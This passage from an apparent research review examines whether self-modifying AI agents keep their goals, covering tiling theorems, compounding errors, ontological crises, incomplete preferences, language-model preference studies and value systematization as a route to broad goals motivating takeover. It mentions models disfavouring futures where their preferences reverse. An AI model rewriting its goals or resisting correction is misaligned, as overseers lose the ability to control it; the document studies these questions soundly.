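An agent could also settle for believing that its successor is very likely right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, though no real computer could run it. A later theory, logical induction, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. Everitt and colleagues noted in their 2018 survey that this theory avoids the Gödelian obstacles to reasoning about improved versions of oneself.

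Removing an obstacle doesn't by itself show that agents will tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the missing positive results. In the paper, one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later stage when given the chance. The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does whatever it would have committed to before learning its situation.

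A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why the decision theory matters. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser refuses. If it knows about the game before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. The rewrite keeps its goal of making money but changes how it makes decisions. A UDT agent pays without needing the rewrite.

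In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation, which makes tiling easy to prove. For any policy that includes a rewrite, there is another that produces the same behaviour without one, and if rewards depend only on behaviour, the two policies are worth the same. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust the choices of a later self.

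Their main theorem concerns a version of the agent that chooses one response at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later. This agent never strictly prefers a rewrite if several assumptions hold. Each rewrite may change only one response and may not trigger further rewrites. The agent must not fail to coordinate with itself, for example by choosing a worse option today because it expects to choose the matching worse option tomorrow. It must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and they concede that this last assumption almost defeats the purpose of the theorem.

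The aim is a theorem for agents that haven't had time to think everything through. This is particularly difficult for updateless decision theory (UDT), because it defers to the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An agent with limited time to think also can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a time when all the consequences have occurred.

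An unsigned and apparently unreviewed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future best choice is off by ε, it can prefer a rewrite by at most ε, and under further assumptions about how it learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. Even if the proof is correct, the average error can be small while occasional errors are large, and one bad rewrite of the learning process could end the learning.

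Demski has since pursued Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems could improve if instances of a UDT agent could communicate, as he describes in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025). According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he has set aside perfecting decision theory to work on a model closer to what happens in AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic agent with limited computing power can trust its successors and be right to do so.

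### Small mistakes that compound

Even an agent that could check its successors might choose among them imperfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model of Everitt and colleagues and removed the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agent has one or more of four flaws, each limited in size by a number ε:

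- It optimises imperfectly, choosing an action whose total expected value may be up to ε below the best available.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its beliefs about what it will observe are wrong by up to ε.
- It is too impatient, with a discount factor below the correct one.

They measured the damage at step t by how much less value the modified agent can expect from then on, compared with the original agent in the same position. Only imperfect optimisation makes the worst case grow with time. With γ again standing for the discount factor, the formula is:

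worst-case loss at step t = min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when discounted to the first step. The agent's initial choice is within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹ × δ can be at most ε, which limits δ to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit rises exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss.

With γ = 0.9 the most an agent can earn is 10. If each ε is 0.01, the formulas give:

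| Flaw | Worst-case loss, out of 10 | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.09 at step 22, about 1 at step 45, all 10 from step 67 | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | No |
| Wrong beliefs | about 1.65 | No |
| Wrong discount factor | Depends on the two discount factors | No |

An agent that optimises just as imperfectly but can't rewrite itself stays within 0.01 throughout. The agents with wrong utilities or beliefs lose value from the start, but they optimise perfectly given their own utilities and beliefs. They therefore never install a successor that would do worse by those standards, so a slightly wrong goal stays slightly wrong.

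These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. The loss may also matter little by the agent's own measure. At step 67 it may lose all 10 units, but at the start those units were worth less than 0.01 to it. Whether this counts as losing its goal depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its makers cared about the distant future and added a discount factor only to keep the calculations manageable, the agent can follow its instructions almost perfectly and still lose what they wanted. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, a total loss becomes possible only after about 920 steps.

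In this model, knowing that it makes mistakes may not protect an agent, because its reasoning about those mistakes is subject to the same error. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying models in which an agent can reason about its own limits more precisely than about everything else, and ask whether such an agent would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly small losses can add up without any discounting. Suppose each revision keeps 99.9% of whatever the agent's goal was just before it. After n revisions the agent keeps 0.999ⁿ of the original goal:

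| Revisions | Share of the original goal left |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

To keep 99% of its goal through 1,000 revisions, an agent can lose only about 0.001% of it in each revision. The risk compounds in the same way if the agent approves each successor because it will probably keep the goal. If each approval has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is about 37%.

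The calculation assumes that each version is copied from the one before it. If the agent instead keeps the original and checks every new version against it, a mistake in one revision need not carry over into the next. A computer can store the original text unchanged through thousands of years of revisions. But later versions of the agent still have to interpret that text, and they may no longer have the concepts used to write it.

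### When the goal's concepts fail

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that revises its ontology, its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. For example, the agent's goal might be to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. It can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal, even though it has made no mistake and hasn't changed the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

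The agent could avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its own observations, which stay the same when its theories change. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model has such a goal, so no crisis can arise there. De Blanc rejects this approach because people who build an agent usually care about the world outside it, and an agent that cares only about its inputs is open to wireheading.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let φ be a rule that takes each state s in the new model and gives a probability that it corresponds to each state r in the old one. The new utility of s is then the average of the old utilities:

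U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second rule that translates in the opposite direction, then looks for the pair of rules that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should get nearly the same result whether it predicts an action's effect in the new model or translates the state into the old model, predicts the effect there, and translates the result back. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc scores the mismatches by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair with the lowest total.

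He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. The best translation the program found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matches the new middle square with the old second or third, each with a probability of about one half.

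De Blanc's agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The same translation treats other goals less kindly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left:

| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the old second square | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

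The agent would now give about half the maximum value to a square that its old goal never mentioned. The two ends translate accurately because the agent can see when it has reached them, but the middle squares all look the same to it.

Even the right-end goal was ambiguous. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, so the agent had no reason to decide which one it wanted. In the new corridor they are different squares, and de Blanc grants that the second reading is just about plausible. The argument for goal preservation doesn't favor either reading, because both score the maximum under the old utility function in every situation it covers. The vegetarian offered vat-grown meat has the same problem.

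De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also always produces a translation, even if the old concept corresponds to nothing real, because some pair of rules must have the lowest mismatch. An agent that wanted to save souls and came to believe there were none would still get a new goal, but it isn't clear that it ought to want one. The problem also matters for tiling. In the essay *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he wants to handle ontology shifts because they seem important for trust between humans and AIs. UDT requires a set of prior beliefs, and he thinks this looks like a drawback when the agent's basic concepts can change.

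### Random errors and errors with a direction

An agent's errors do much more damage if they all point the same way. Suppose one drive in an agent's utility function has a weight of 0.5, and each revision moves the weight by 0.001. If the direction is random each time, after 1,000 revisions the weight will typically be about 0.03 from its starting value, because random steps largely cancel out. If every revision moves it up, it ends at 1.5, three times its starting value.

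Mistakes in copying, and in judging which successor is best, could be random in this way. Part of the error in de Blanc's translation also looks random. The corridor is the same from both ends, so the slight preference for one side of the middle square (0.503 against 0.496) probably arose by chance in the computer's search.

Discounting biases mistakes towards the distant future. The agents that Tětek and colleagues study can suffer their largest losses there, because those losses count for least, so an agent may perform well for a long time before it fails. Choosing successors by tests biases errors towards those the tests miss, because a version that passes can survive whatever else it does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result of this kind, in which a system never modifies its goal but its true score falls because the proxy it uses to measure progress differs from its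 objective. When an agent translates its goal into a new ontology, the translation favours distinctions that affect the agent's predictions and may blur others that mattered to the goal.

None of these directions leads to a simpler goal by itself. A successor can pass a test with a complicated trick as well as with a simple one. Random changes tend to make a goal longer to describe, for example by turning a weight of 0.5 into 0.5317. In the corridor, the goal "stand on the second square" became "stand on the second square or, about half as good, the third". A new world-model might make some goals shorter to express, but an agent would still need a reason to prefer those goals.

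## Why would an agent with conflicting or incomplete preferences settle on one objective?

Goal preservation can't answer nostalgebraist's question of how an agent with unsettled goals would come to have a fixed one. One answer is that an agent with conflicting goals wastes effort working against itself. Another is that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses trades it would have wanted.

### Selves that take turns

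An agent whose goals change over time is much like several agents with different goals who share the same resources. For example, Alice the werewolf might spend her weeks as a woman repairing what she broke as a wolf, only to break it again when she next changes.

Her two selves can both do better by compromising than by fighting, as long as fighting uses up some value and both can trust the deal. The stronger self gets the larger share. To use invented numbers, suppose their shared body can produce 20 units of value a month, but each self gets only 6 because the fight between them uses up the other 8. Either self could try to get rid of the other for good, and the winner would have 15 a month after losses from the struggle. If their chances are even, each expects 7.5 from trying, so both do better by merging into a single agent that gives each of them 10. If the woman has a 90% chance of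 winning, she expects 13.5 and would refuse an even split. But the wolf then expects only 1.5, so a split of 15 to 5 is better for both.

When an agent's preferences change back and forth over time, a compromise between them is hard to trust because the agent could break it after each change. A person who plans to get up early but expects to want more sleep in the morning can put the alarm clock across the room, but that is a weak constraint. An agent that can rewrite its own code could bind its later self much more firmly, but it could also delete the preferences that conflict with its current ones. If it did, its final objective would depend on which preferences were in control when it first became able to modify itself.

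The argument also depends on each self seeing the others as rivals. A twenty-year-old student who hopes to be wiser at forty doesn't want to lock in her present values. An agent with this attitude has no conflict between its selves to end by settling on one objective.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The woman with two job offers isn't in conflict with anyone, so she needs a different reason to change. The usual reason given is the risk of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. She prefers the law job with the extra £500 (A+) to the law job without it (A), but ranks neither against the teaching job (B).

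1. She holds an offer of A+, and someone offers to exchange it for B. Nothing in her preferences counts against the exchange, so she may accept.
2. She now holds B, and someone offers to exchange it for A. Again she may accept.
3. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+ and knew in advance which exchanges were coming.

A dealer could then sell her the upgrade from A to A+ for £400 and repeat the cycle. Ten rounds would cost her £4,000. She could stop these losses by completing her preferences. If she ranked teaching above both law jobs, for example, she would make the first exchange and refuse the second.

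### Why a committee would sign a contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a more general argument that an agent with incomplete preferences does better by committing itself to complete ones. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that nothing was wrong with incomplete preferences, and he credits a colleague with changing his mind.

They model the agent as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The members in their example are themselves, John and David, who have to share a pizza:

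| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David start with one pizza and accept an offer to swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, those two swaps would have taken them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both want.

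Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the members sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which each gives up one of these vetoes. Suppose that on half of all evenings David and John start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Signing the contract raises David's average from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

A plain exchange of vetoes doesn't always work. If they begin with mushroom on only 20% of evenings, David gives up his anchovy far more often than he gains any, and he would refuse to sign. The solution is to make his concession uncertain. When they sign, they make a random draw that removes David's veto with a probability of 25% and otherwise leaves it in place. That probability keeps the total amount of anchovy unchanged, so the contract only replaces mushroom with pepperoni:

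| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives his up, David does so with 25% probability | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If the draw removes David's veto, the committee has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If David keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked, but both now beat mushroom. A utility function can describe this second case too, by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number.

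Before the contract, no utility function could describe the committee's preferences. It would have had to assign anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, although the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The woman's preferences have the same structure, with teaching in place of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences can always gain by filling it at random with the right probabilities. An agent has no such contract left to sign only if a utility function can describe its preferences.

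They offer the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This would make sense if a designer or a training process had chosen the preferences in advance, but it is odd for an agent that makes both decisions itself. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both would accept, though they could then bet against each other. Bargaining over how to share the gains could also break down.

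The argument also applies to markets. Most economists deny that a real market behaves like a single utility maximiser, and Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. If the economists are right, it may be because such contracts are expensive to arrange. They might be easier to arrange between the parts of a single mind.

### Avoiding losses without filling the gaps

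In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies that a competent agent needs complete preferences. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than some alternative. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them shows this. According to the best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of those axioms, so the theorem can't show that an agent needs complete preferences. The complete class theorem is about strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it also assumes complete preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money for certain, but they don't constrain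 its preferences.

Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and they rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses. A person who prefers law to teaching, teaching to medicine, and medicine to law wants to make every trade in that cycle. The woman with two job offers may make her trades, but her preferences don't require her to. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A+, she refuses A, which is worse, and keeps the teaching job without having to decide whether she prefers teaching to law.

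This policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. The policy could fail only if every remaining option were worse than one the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have made the choices that led there. If the agent can't foresee the trades, Thornley attributes any loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

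One commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and asked for a more compelling case against completeness. The dispute is partly about what counts as a "coherence theorem". Thornley's main point still holds, because nobody has derived completeness from the avoidance of loss alone. However, the policy that protects an agent from the money pump depends on remembering which options it has turned down. An agent that rewrites itself might delete that record, and the money pump would then work on it again.

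In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) developed a general rule of this kind for choosing between whole plans. At each choice, the agent picks any plan it now finds acceptable that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen.

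One worry is that the rule in effect completes the woman's preferences. After turning down A+, she will refuse A for good, just as if she preferred teaching. Petersen answers with a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. The plans that were acceptable at the start are what matter on this view.

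Gaps in an agent's preferences can close when unforeseen options appear. If the woman didn't know about A when she chose teaching over A+, then once A appeared, teaching would be her only acceptable choice, even though she can't rank it against A. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for agents with transitive preferences in settings without chance events. If the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, the best option in each group always stays open to it, however many choices it faces. The woman might lose her indecision about badly paid law jobs, but never about the best law job and the best teaching job.

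A critic replied to Petersen that the rule merely completes the preferences at the start, because the agent somehow picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. This matters to the critic because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that accept being shut down, and that proposal would depend on what the agent does rather than on what it might have done.

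### What each side needs

The two sides are closer than they seem, because an agent that followed Petersen's rule would behave much like one with complete preferences in every choice it had foreseen. Unlike the pizza committee with its vetoes, it would see that accepting both swaps leads to more pepperoni and less mushroom, and would choose a plan that accepts both. It would get the benefit of the contract by planning, without changing its preferences.

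Thornley and Petersen therefore need to assume an agent that looks ahead and remembers which options it has passed up. Wentworth and Lorell need to assume one that can bind itself but couldn't get the same gains by planning, since an agent that could would have no reason to edit its goals. An agent might still prefer complete preferences because they are easier to follow, as it would no longer have to remember which options it had turned down, but its present preferences don't determine how it should complete them.

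Wentworth and Lorell also need the contract to count as an improvement, which isn't obvious. On any single evening, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and the committee ranks neither pair. The gain appears only in the totals. David and John each have a utility function, so each can see that his average utility rises. But an agent with incomplete preferences needn't be made up of members with utility functions and vetoes. The woman's preferences between teaching and law may be incomplete because she hasn't thought enough about the two careers.

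For an agent without such members, the case for the contract depends on how it should choose between gambles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends the principle that an agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes holds the law job and which the teaching job, then adds £500 to the left one. By this principle, the woman should take the left envelope. The rival principle lets her take either, because however the coin landed, she can't rank the contents of one envelope against the contents of the other. An agent that followed the rival principle would not need to sign the pizza contract.

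### Compromise as a weighted sum

If the parts of an agent do agree on a compromise, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes its form. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it in terms of Pareto-optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for another. If the parties share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

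U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its value to the woman on one axis and its value to the wolf on the other. The agent can choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin, so every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable. This means the achievable points form a shape with no dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, and at any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights on the woman's and the wolf's values.

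The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. So if the woman deletes the wolf without losing anything herself, the result is still a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for her and 0 for the wolf. Which Pareto-optimal outcome the parts reach depends on the balance of power between them.

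### When the weights move

If an agent's parts disagree about facts as well as aims, each part can expect to do better than it would under any fixed weighting of their aims. In an example from Critch, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and the other is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

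A robot with equal, fixed weights would never do this. It would score a split at 20 and a whole cake for either owner at 15, so it would split the cake whatever colour it saw. If the robot instead multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the colour it sees, a red tint puts the weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the whole cake to the owner who expected red then scores 27, against 20 for a split.

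Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy must work in this way. The agent judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it updates the weights as follows:

new weight of a part ∝ starting weight × probability the part gave to everything observed so far

Suppose two parts start with equal weights. At each step, one of them gave a probability of 0.6 to what the agent then observes, and the other gave it 0.4. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

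| Observations favouring the first part | Ratio of weights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 to 50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88 to 12 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98 to 2 |

The table assumes that every observation favours the same part. If six of ten favour it and the other four favour its rival by the same factor, the shares are about 69 to 31.

A drive can therefore gain control over what the agent pursues by being right about the facts. A cruel drive would displace a kind one if it predicted better, and both would have agreed to this in advance because each expected to predict better. Critch suggests that if people work roughly like this, the shift in weights might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

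This process can reduce many drives to a few, but only when the drives come with different beliefs. If they all rely on the same model of the world, as drives in a single mind may, their weights never change. The process also favours drives with accurate beliefs, whether or not their aims are simple. In one sense the agent's goal never changes, because it follows a policy that the drives could have written down at the start. The same was true of the AI whose aim depended on a mathematical conjecture.

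Critch lists further limits. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in practice they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. It also assumes a clear boundary between the machine's workings and its environment, which an agent that can edit itself doesn't have.

### How consistent are language models?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how coherent language models' stated preferences are by testing whether they fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked each model to choose one. They asked each question in both orders and pooled repeated answers to reduce the influence of position and chance. They then fitted a function to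 the answers that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread around that average.

Larger models' preferences fitted such a function better. Random choices would form a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues don't take this as evidence that present models actively resist such changes.

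The test can't show that the models' preferences are complete, because a model that must answer A or B can't say that it is unable to rank them. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a model could consistently lean towards one answer without having a settled view. A better test would be to improve one option slightly, as the firm did with its £500, and check whether the answer changes.

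Consistency at one moment also differs from consistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to 60 months later. The choices of GPT-4o closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people, and the fit improved with model size. An agent that discounts in this way changes its ranking as a date approaches. Suppose it divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it must wait:

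| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 arrives now | 1,000 | 938 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 arrives in a year | 455 | 536 | $1,500 |

Like the man with the alarm clock, this agent plans a year ahead to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one when the time comes. The experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, so it didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices. But a model can pass the test for cycles and still have preferences that reverse in this way.

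Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models that make mistakes make the same ones each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times has only bias. The study calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

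The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among repeated attempts at the same question, where attempts longer than the median varied more than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

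Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AIs may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the model improves. For example, if a small model's error is 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model's is 0.05 from each, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% even though variance halves. The measure also requires a right answer to compare with, so it can't be applied directly to an agent's open-ended goals. They also warn that where developers train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable.

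The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers before testing them for consistency, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to group size. A model can therefore have fairly consistent preferences on average and still act on them erratically. An agent that rewrites its goals acts on a single sample, and may not be able to undo the change. In neither study could a model edit its own preferences, so the results show how consistent a model is after training, not whether it would repair its inconsistencies.

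### Consistent but not simple

Resolving every conflict and gap in an agent's preferences would still not determine its goal. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, any of which would keep an agent from paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. With ten outcomes, there are more than 3.6 million strict rankings. The pressure towards coherence that AI Impacts describes could push an agent towards one of these rankings, but it doesn't favour those with short descriptions.

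A compromise between values may even keep a goal complex. Suppose an agent merges a hundred values into one weighted sum, which is consistent but not simple. If someone proposes deleting the value with the smallest weight, the part of the agent that bargained for that weight will object. The merged agent will object too, because the deletion makes the future slightly worse by its present goal. It would agree only if the deletion brought a greater benefit, such as freeing resources for the other ninety-nine values. Otherwise, a simpler goal has to come from some process other than the search for consistency. One such process is value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.

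## Would the objective it settles on be simple?

A child who loves the family dog may come to care about foxes and whales, and eventually about the suffering of animals in general. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks an AI could systematize its values in a similar way. In *Value systematization* (2023), he calls this the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give it a reason to take over.

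### Theories of value

Ngo compares how an agent revises its values to how science progresses. General relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as traits that raise genetic fitness. Scientists want theories that are simple but also match the data. An agent revising its values has no such data to match, and Ngo suggests that it instead weighs simplicity against keeping its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism.

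Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This goal accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict or don't settle a question, but utilitarians have to accept conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

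A rough formula, which isn't Ngo's own, shows the trade-off:

cost of new values = length of their description + λ × number of present verdicts they reverse

Suppose a woman's moral rules take 300 words to state. A single principle would take 20 words but reverse 14 of her current verdicts. If she counts each reversal as 10 extra words (λ = 10), the principle's total is 20 + 140 = 160, which is less than 300, so she adopts it. If λ is 30, the total is 440, and she keeps her rules.

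One commenter on Ngo's post objected that utilitarianism is only an attempt to systematize human values, and that it goes much too far towards simplicity. He compared it to the theory that the world is an infinitely big jumble of random stuff, which is simpler than our best physics but predicts that we should dissolve into chaos at any moment. The comparison also shows a weakness in the parallel with science. We can reject the jumble theory because we don't dissolve, but an agent has only its old values by which to judge whether it has oversimplified them. Once it has replaced them, it no longer has a reason to count the loss as a mistake.

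People also systematize some values much more than others. Ngo notes that we rarely feel the urge to systematize our taste in food. Even in morality, people differ in how much they systematize. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked twelve groups about acts that are disgusting or disrespectful but harm nobody. Only among University of Pennsylvania students did a majority (73%) tolerate a particularly shocking example, on the principle that nobody was getting hurt. Working-class adults he interviewed a few blocks away were often baffled that he wanted a reason at all. The preference for a single moral principle may therefore depend more on education than on intelligence. Ngo warns against generalising from human morality and thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than we do.

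### Simple in whose terms?

An agent that systematizes its values has to state the new ones using concepts it already uses to predict the world. As Ngo remarks, it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. Two agents with the same values but different concepts could therefore simplify those values differently.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the corner instead. It had learned something like "go to the top right, and once there, go to the cheese". "Get the cheese" is shorter in English, but the corner was evidently easier for the network to learn, and both goals had earned the same reward in training. Kokotajlo says that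 predicting which concepts a network will learn easily is still more a matter of judgment than of science, and that even judgment may not be reliable.

Kokotajlo also lists a more general hypothesis about simple goals as one possibility among many. A capable AI with almost any goal might try to perform well in training, because doing so would help it pursue that goal later. Training would then do little to favor one goal over another, and the AI might end up with whichever was simplest or most salient to it.

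Simpler values needn't make the whole agent simpler. A person who follows the rule "never lie" has little to work out, whereas a utilitarian has to predict how a lie would affect everyone's welfare. Ngo replies that a utilitarian can work out useful rules once and then follow them in most cases. He adds that people with many separate rules have difficulties too, such as endless debates about how each rule applies to modern life. But he accepts that simple values might require a more complicated model of the world, and leaves open which kind of simplicity training would favour.

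### What pushes a network each way

Ngo suggests several sources of conservatism in neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights a little at a time, so a network's values should normally change slowly. The layers nearest the input can be harder to change than later ones, because the training signal weakens on its way back to them, and this may protect core values stored there. Developers might also build in conservatism, since a model whose core values kept shifting would be unreliable.

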